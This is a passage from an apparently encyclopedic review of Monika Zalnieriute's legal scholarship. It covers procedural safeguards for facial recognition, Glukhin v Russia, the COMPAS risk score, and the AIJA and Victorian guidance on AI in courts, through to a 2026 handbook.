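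She argues that making the procedures compulsory does not solve the problem, because companies' compliance departments turn the law into checklists, which judges then accept as evidence that the companies have obeyed the law. She reports that 26 recent studies of the GDPR and US privacy laws found no meaningful effect on people's privacy.

Her examples support the theory unevenly. Facebook's Oversight Board fits it well, since the board reviews individual decisions and leaves the company's wider policies and business model alone. Google's 2019 AI advisory council is a poor example because her complaint is about too little transparency. Google abandoned the council after employees protested against the appointment of an anti-LGBTI campaigner, and Zalnieriute criticises the company for refusing to explain how it had chosen her. Her third example is IBM's sale of surveillance technology to police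 in the Philippines, which she connects to the killings in President Duterte's war on drugs. It shows a company putting profit before human rights, but it has little to do with procedure.

Zalnieriute's criticism of the GDPR is also hard to reconcile with her work on ICANN, which changed its WHOIS policy only when it was threatened with fines under the GDPR. The important distinction in that case was between voluntary and binding rules. Procedural fetishism concerns a different distinction, between rules about process and limits on conduct, and she often treats the two distinctions as one. The duties in Bridges were both procedural and binding, so her criticism of corporate self-regulation doesn't apply to them.

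Her remedy is a "new digital constitution". The phrase comes from a wider debate about applying constitutional principles to the online world, the subject of a symposium in the same journal that Golia (2023) introduces in *Societal Constitutionalism in the Digital World*. Zalnieriute's version would include:

- binding duties for technology companies, possibly through an international treaty on data privacy
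- outright bans on some uses of personal data and biometrics
- higher taxes on the largest companies, and their break-up or conversion into public utilities
- a say for the public in how these companies are run
- recognition of the cheap labour and minerals that AI takes from poorer countries, and more attention to Indigenous peoples.

Zalnieriute cites Hugo Grotius to show that international law can bind companies. Grotius, a 17th-century jurist and counsel to the Dutch East India Company, put private companies and public bodies in the same legal category to justify the company's seizure of a Portuguese ship. The precedent therefore gave a company rights and no duties, but it weakens the claim that international law has only ever been about states. Her programme is more a list of directions than a constitution. She again leaves the terms of the treaty open, and giving the public a say in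 running companies would itself require procedures, such as rules about who votes on what.

### Do procedures restrain the police?

Zalnieriute accepts that procedural safeguards have value but objects to relying on them alone. Her critics can answer that binding procedures restrain power and produce the evidence people need to challenge the substance of a policy.

Bridges supports them on both points. The court called the force's discretion "impermissibly wide" partly because nothing confined the cameras to places where officers had reason to expect someone on the watchlist. A policy that fixes this has to rule out some deployments, so the demand for clearer rules also limited what police could do. The equality duty led South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police to have the National Physical Laboratory test their software. Its 2023 report found no statistically significant difference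 between ethnic groups at the recommended setting, but more false matches for black people at lower settings. Anyone can now ask a force which setting it uses, whereas a person who suspected discrimination previously had little evidence to take to court.

Later events also give Zalnieriute some support. South Wales Police said after the judgment that nothing in it "fundamentally undermines" the use of facial recognition, and resumed using the cameras after addressing the court's criticisms. The procedures affected how the police scan crowds but left open whether they should. But this doesn't show that the ruling legitimised the expansion, because the High Court had already approved the system under looser rules. If Bridges had lost his appeal, the police could have expanded it without the new limits.

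Bans are not always more durable than procedural safeguards. San Francisco and several other American cities banned official use of facial recognition, but by 2022 some US jurisdictions had begun to lift temporary bans, as Matulionyte and Zalnieriute (2024) note in *Facial Recognition in the Modern State*. A legislature can repeal a ban when crime rises, but the duty to act "in accordance with the law" is harder to remove because it comes from a treaty.

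### Two edited books

The procedural fetishism argument also appears as the last chapter of *Money, Power, and AI: Automated Banks and Automated States* (2023), which Zalnieriute edited with Zofia Bednarz. Their introduction, *AI at the Intersection of Money and Power*, uses "automated state" to mean a public administration that exists to serve communities but copies the procedures, aims and technology of the financial industry, rather than a government run by machines. For example, China's Social Credit System has roots in automated credit scoring, and Robodebt used a kind of data analysis that banks had long used to detect fraud.

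The definition is useful because it emphasises the people who choose the software and what they want from it. It fits Robodebt well, since the agency pursued welfare recipients much as a lender pursues debtors, but it is less suited to the police, because scanning a crowd for suspects does not resemble a bank's work.

The editors say that the book aims to identify new safeguards, and they present Zalnieriute's chapter as a "counter-perspective". In her chapter, Tatiana Cutts also criticises a popular safeguard, human supervision. She argues that officials cannot give a prediction its proper weight if they don't know the reasons for it. This is less of a problem for face matching than for a risk score, because an officer can at least compare the two pictures.

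Zalnieriute edited *The Cambridge Handbook of Facial Recognition in the Modern State* (2024) with Rita Matulionyte of Macquarie University. It came out of an online conference in September 2022 and FaceAI, a project that the Lithuanian Research Council funded from 2021 to 2023. Its 19 chapters cover the technology and its regulation on five continents. In the introduction, Matulionyte and Zalnieriute write that no country yet has a comprehensive legal framework for government use of facial recognition.

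In *Power and Protest*, her own chapter in the handbook, Zalnieriute argues for prohibiting facial recognition in public spaces and for imposing binding human rights duties on the companies that supply it. She describes a police database in India that included "habitual protesters", and cameras that the Chilean government used to identify demonstrators in 2019 and 2020. Police sometimes ask the public for help, as in Dallas in 2020, when they appealed on Twitter for videos of illegal activity at Black Lives Matter protests and people reportedly sent them clips of K-pop stars. Her 2014 case from Oakland is weaker than some of the others because it depends on an arrested journalist's belief that monitoring software had led the police to him.

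Other contributors prefer narrower bans. Nessa Lynch and Liz Campbell, who write about Australia and New Zealand, think lawmakers can prohibit unacceptable uses and allow less hazardous ones. The EU took a similar approach in its AI Act of 2024, which bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for purposes such as finding missing people and suspects in serious crimes. Zalnieriute had seen the draft Act's prohibitions as a possible first sign of substantive regulation. In the final version, police generally need approval from a judge or an independent authority to use an exception, so the ban itself depends on a procedural safeguard.

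### Glukhin v Russia

On 23 August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. The police identified Glukhin from Telegram posts and CCTV, apparently with facial recognition, and then used live facial recognition to find him in the metro. They arrested him within a week. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for not notifying the authorities of a one-man demonstration.

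In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights gave the first judgment by an international court on facial recognition. Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, but the court could still rule on earlier events. It found that Russia had violated the rights to freedom of expression and private life. Russian law set no real limits on the technology, and the court said that police use of it needs detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse. The court found no "pressing social need" to use such an intrusive tool on a peaceful protester, and warned of a chilling effect on others.

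In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), a case note in the *American Journal of International Law*, Zalnieriute welcomes the result but criticises the reasoning as another instance of procedural fetishism. She argues that by concentrating on Russia's missing safeguards, the court implied that facial recognition in public would be acceptable with those safeguards in place. The judges say they are not deciding whether the technology can be justified in general, and she reads this as approval. The note makes two errors about Bridges, dating it to 2019 and describing it as a case against the New South Wales police.

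That reading is hard to accept, because declining to decide a question is different from answering yes. The judgment also has more substance than she allows. The European Court of Human Rights concluded that using the technology on Glukhin was "incompatible with the ideals and values of a democratic society". Its finding that there was no pressing social need does not depend on Russia's poor rules, so better rules would not have changed the outcome. Protest, which the Court of Appeal had left aside in Bridges, was central here. Zalnieriute is right, though, that the finding is narrow. It rests on the offence being trivial and the protester peaceful, so it does not rule out facial recognition at a demonstration where the police suspect a more serious offence.

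She also suspects that the court was strict because the government was Russia's. Her evidence is *Big Brother Watch v UK* (2021), in which the same court accepted British mass surveillance in principle and looked only for better safeguards. The comparison is suggestive, but that case was about intercepting communications in bulk, not picking out a known protester. A better test would be a case where police in a democracy with detailed rules used live facial recognition to arrest someone like Glukhin.

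## AI in the courts and the return to Europe, 2021 to 2026

In her work on welfare agencies and the police, Zalnieriute relied on independent courts to correct unlawful automation. From 2021 she also examined what happens when the courts themselves adopt AI.

### From agencies to judges

She began with *Technology and the Judicial Role* (2021), a book chapter she wrote with her UNSW colleague Felicity Bell. They ask how machine learning and other new tools might affect judges' sense of themselves and *judicial values*, the standards people expect courts to meet. The values they examine are transparency and accountability, independence, impartiality, diversity and efficiency.

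A month after the chapter appeared, she made a submission to the Australian Law Reform Commission, which was reviewing the law on judicial impartiality. *Technology and the Courts* (Zalnieriute, 2021) argues that technology can make judges more or less impartial. Software that assigns cases at random prevents anyone from picking a sympathetic judge, and a case management system can reveal irregularities that point to corruption. She is more worried about software that comes closer to making the decision. Some systems only advise, such as Mexico's EXPERTIUS, which helps judges and clerks work out whether someone is eligible for a pension. Others perform most of the task under human supervision or, in principle, decide alone.

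An AI tool's distance from the court's decision is only a rough guide to its risk. Poland's AI-powered system for allocating cases, for example, has faced a legal challenge over its opacity, errors and potential for manipulation. This example comes from the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Principles to guide the safe use of AI in courts and tribunals*, part of a report on AI for the Australian state of Victoria.

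Her submission also covers software that analyses judges' decisions. Researchers at Macquarie had built a program to find patterns in migration decisions by Australia's Federal Circuit Court. Zalnieriute warns that such statistics may feed public distrust, and that lawyers may tailor their arguments to each judge's record. She is less convincing here, because if two judges treat similar cases very differently, the software has revealed a problem with impartiality rather than caused it. Raw figures can mislead, since one judge may hear weaker cases than another, but better analysis can account for that. In 2016 an Australian appeal court similarly said that such figures normally need an analysis of the individual judgments behind them.

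### The guide for judges

By then Zalnieriute was lead investigator on a joint project between UNSW and the Australasian Institute of Judicial Administration (AIJA), a research and training body for courts. The project led to *AI Decision-Making and the Courts* (Bell, Bennett Moses and colleagues, 2022), which she and four colleagues wrote for judges, tribunal members and court administrators. The AIJA published it in June 2022 and released a revised edition in December 2023.

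The guide covers tools that courts use themselves, and tools that lawyers, parties and legislators use in ways that affect the courts. They range from expert systems to machine learning, and they do very different jobs:

- Court staff can use software to handle electronic filing, sort incoming cases and turn speech into text.
- Lawyers can use it to find the relevant documents among thousands, or to predict how a case will end.
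- Online systems can help people resolve disputes.
- Judges can receive advice, such as a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

The 2023 edition added coverage of generative AI such as ChatGPT. Zalnieriute probably contributed mainly to the first edition. The UNSW Allens Hub's *Updated report for the AIJA on the use of AI in courts* credits the revision to three of her co-authors, although the citation for that edition still includes her name. She did not co-write the update by Bell, Bennett Moses and colleagues (2026).

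The guide assesses AI against six judicial values. The examples in the table come from Zalnieriute's submission; from *AI is creeping into our courts. Should we be concerned?* (2022), a Technology Decisions article about the guide; and from the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Principles for responsible and fair use of AI in courts and tribunals*, which bases its account of judicial values on the guide.

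| Judicial value | How AI can help | How AI can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Open justice | Automatic transcripts make hearings easier to follow, especially for people with hearing impairments. | An automated process may leave no hearing for the public to watch. |
| Accountability | Case management software can expose irregularities. | Judges may be unable to give full reasons if they don't understand the tool. |
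| Impartiality and equality before the law | Random allocation stops people from choosing their judge. | Historical data can carry past discrimination into new decisions. |
| Procedural fairness | Software can prompt a judge to consider every relevant factor. | People cannot challenge a result if they don't know how the tool reached it. |
| Access to justice | Legal advice may become cheaper and waiting times shorter. | People without internet access or digital skills may find the courts harder to use. |
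| Efficiency | Staff and judges save time on routine work. | Courts may put speed ahead of a fair process. |

Much of the guide's advice consists of questions, such as whether the court keeps a register of the AI systems it uses, and whether people can challenge a result if they think the data was wrong or the system ignored something relevant. Raftery (2023), writing for the US National Center for State Courts, found these questions more helpful than the guide's conclusions, though the guide does firmly conclude that AI that made judicial decisions would deny procedural fairness. Lyria Bennett Moses, in UNSW's *AI Insider*, also prefers questions to rules. Questions are useful to a court deciding whether to buy transcription software, but less useful to a defendant, who cannot appeal because a judge failed to ask one.

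### A risk score in sentencing

A reoffending score can affect several of these values at once. The best-known tool is COMPAS, which some US courts use in decisions about bail and sentencing. It combines 137 answers about a defendant, on matters such as previous arrests, whether the defendant's parents separated and whether the defendant sometimes feels discouraged. The defence, the prosecution and the judge cannot see how the score is calculated.

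Technology Decisions recounts the 2013 case of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower. His lawyers and the prosecution agreed on a year in county jail followed by supervision, but the judge saw a high COMPAS score, rejected the deal and gave him two years. According to the news organisation ProPublica, the judge later reduced this to 18 months, after the tool's designer testified that he had not created it for sentencing.

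In an invented example, a tool rates defendants from 1 to 10, and a man scores 8. His four previous convictions might account for 5 points and everything else for 3, or the convictions might account for only 1 point and the other 7 come from his postcode, his parents' divorce and the number of times the police have stopped him. If the convictions explain most of the score, his lawyer can argue that the judge has already considered them and should not count them twice. If the postcode and the divorce explain it, she can argue that he faces a longer sentence for things that are not crimes and that he may not have chosen. Because the tool's workings are secret, she and the judge see only the 8 and cannot tell which argument applies.

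The man therefore cannot answer part of the case against him, a failure of procedural fairness. The judge cannot fully explain the sentence, so an appeal court and the public have less to examine. The record of police stops may reflect where officers patrol, which threatens equality before the law. Investigating these problems would take an expert, and the Victorian Law Reform Commission cites a Canadian finding that even the best-funded litigants would struggle to do it.

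In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed COMPAS scores provided that judges know the tool's limitations and do not let it make the decision for them. Zalnieriute's best argument in response is that judges would not accept an expert witness who offered no qualifications, no explanation of their method and no assurance that their evidence was reliable, so they should not accept the same from software. But she goes too far when she writes that judges must take the scores at face value, because by her own account they still have to consider a defendant's arguments about other factors that affect the risk.

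She proposes open-source software, as she did for police facial recognition. That would be enough for a simple points system like the one above, but not for machine learning. Letting the defence rerun the tool with one answer changed could be more useful, and the company could keep its code secret. If the man's score fell from 8 to 5 without the divorce, his lawyer could base her argument on that difference.

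Openness would not settle the dispute about bias either. In 2016 ProPublica examined about 10,000 defendants in Florida and found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. The company replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both findings can be true. Researchers have since proved that if recorded reoffending rates differ between two groups, an imperfect tool generally cannot meet both standards of fairness. Someone has to choose between them, and a legislature seems better suited to do so than a software company.

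### The case for AI in court

The main argument for AI in court is that justice is slow and expensive. The Supreme Court of Victoria told the Victorian Law Reform Commission that courts should also consider the risks of not adopting AI, such as continued human error and bias, and missing out on savings that could make justice more accessible.

Software can make judges more consistent too. Zalnieriute accepts this, but objects that most such systems are for government administration, where decisions need less discretion, and that telling judges how to decide may compromise their independence. Yet judges already get a good deal of guidance from statutes, sentencing guidelines and appeal courts. Who gives the guidance seems to matter more than whether judges receive it. Legislatures and appeal courts give it in public and can be held to account, but neither may be true of a software company.

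People's sense of fairness also matters, since courts depend on public trust. Raftery describes experiments in which someone was refused a refund, was denied bail or received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. Participants thought the outcome was less fair when an algorithm had decided it. A hearing seemed to improve their opinion of the algorithm more than a clear explanation did. This is a problem for people who rely on transparency to build trust. It also means a court could make a bad system more acceptable by adding a hearing, which is the kind of danger Zalnieriute had in mind when she wrote about procedural fetishism.

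AI may also eventually write judgments as well as judges do. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* quotes Australia's Chief Justice, Stephen Gageler, who expected a language model to match or surpass an individual judge's "predictive power" within two years, if it had not already. Better models would weaken objections based on errors, and an open system could meet Zalnieriute's objection to secrecy.

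Bennett Moses argues that judges exercise judgment, which is different from predicting a result or producing the text of a decision. In UNSW's article she says that even perfect-looking decisions would leave "a process problem". She still has to explain what litigants lose if the result is just as good. One answer is that they lose a person who has considered their arguments and is responsible for the outcome. That seems a real loss in a murder trial but a much smaller one in a dispute over a parking fine.

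### Uptake in Victoria

The clearest evidence that policymakers have used the guide comes from Victoria. In October 2024 the Victorian Law Reform Commission published a consultation paper, *Artificial Intelligence in Victoria's Courts and Tribunals*, which proposed eight principles. Six correspond to the guide's values, often paired with a related idea, as in "transparency and open justice". The other two, privacy and human oversight, came from general principles for regulating AI.

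The Victorian Law Reform Commission's final report, published after July 2025, kept all eight principles and recommended that courts apply them. Nobody consulted had opposed them, perhaps because they were so general. The Commission heard that some terms might be meaningless without further guidance, and it made several principles more specific. Under the revised principles, courts should tell people when AI has materially influenced a decision that significantly affects their rights. Court users should keep the option of dealing with a person, and any assessment of efficiency should include AI's environmental impact.

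The guide had mostly offered questions, but the report also recommended that guidelines for judges prohibit AI for judicial decision-making while allowing supportive uses. Everyone who gave a view on this agreed.

The Victorian Law Reform Commission calls the guide the first to examine in detail the challenges and opportunities of AI in Australian courts, and notes that the Supreme Court of Victoria's guidelines for litigants refer to it. But the court had no plans to issue guidelines for its judges. The guide has influenced advice to the courts, but there is little evidence yet that it has changed how judges work.

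### Lithuania and Brussels

Zalnieriute moved back to Europe gradually. From 2021, while still at UNSW, she was also a senior fellow at the Lithuanian Centre for Social Sciences, a research institute in Vilnius. (A speaker page for the privacy conference CPDP calls her an associate professor at UNSW, but Vrije Universiteit Brussel gives her former rank there as senior lecturer.)

She and Agnė Limantė, a researcher at the centre's Law Institute, then led a project on AI in the courts from 2023 to 2025, with €150,000 from the Research Council of Lithuania. They called it TeismAI, a pun on *teismai*, the Lithuanian word for courts. Her Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship in Brussels is on the same subject. Its project, "AI in Courts: Judicial Values in the Age of AI", runs from 2025 to 2027 and is worth €216,240. She has kept her positions at Vilnius University and the centre.

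According to Vilnius University Faculty of Law, she also received the Human Rights Award from Lithuania's Ministry of Justice in 2024 and the Data Protection Award from the country's State Data Protection Inspectorate in 2025.

### The 2026 handbook

The TeismAI grant supported *The Cambridge Handbook of AI and Technologies in Courts*, which Zalnieriute and Limantė (2026) edited. Cambridge University Press published it on 30 April 2026, according to the Law Institute of the Lithuanian Centre for Social Sciences. Its 45 chapters, by 72 authors from 25 countries, cover normative arguments, the views of different disciplines, challenges to judicial values, and the experience of individual jurisdictions.

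The country chapters describe courts at very different stages of adopting AI. Brazil's judiciary has announced more than 100 AI initiatives in recent years. Türkiye has put its legal proceedings online. It has few sophisticated AI applications, but its highest courts are exploring them. In Nigeria, courts with long backlogs see promise in AI but lack infrastructure, money and training for judges.

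Some contributors question ideas that Zalnieriute's work depends on. One chapter on governance finds a "misplaced faith" that legal obligations can give enough enforceable guidance, whereas she has argued for binding duties since her work on ICANN. Another chapter argues that research on AI and courts concentrates too much on how judges decide cases and neglects the other things courts do. A chapter on efficiency is closer to her approach, using Brazil to show that "efficiency" has several competing meanings and that its neutral appearance can hide political choices nobody has voted on.

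In their conclusion, Zalnieriute and Limantė write that courts will integrate AI and that the remaining question is how, a point they repeated when the Law Institute announced the book in May 2026. They want a "human-centred" approach that neither rejects AI nor accepts it uncritically. This position is much milder than Zalnieriute's call to prohibit facial recognition in public spaces.

It is a fair description of transcription, translation and legal research, but many judges still reject AI that decides cases. In March 2026, a month before the handbook came out, Australia's Council of Chief Justices published a new edition of its conduct guide. The Administrative Review Tribunal's president quoted the guide's rule in a speech: "Judges must not use Generative AI for judicial decision-making." The rule allows "supportive uses", but courts disagree on what these are. New South Wales bars its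 judges from using generative AI to analyse evidence for a judgment or even to proofread one, while guidance in England and Wales accepts generative AI as a potentially useful secondary tool. The difference matters because a judge who relies on an AI summary of the evidence may never notice what it left out.
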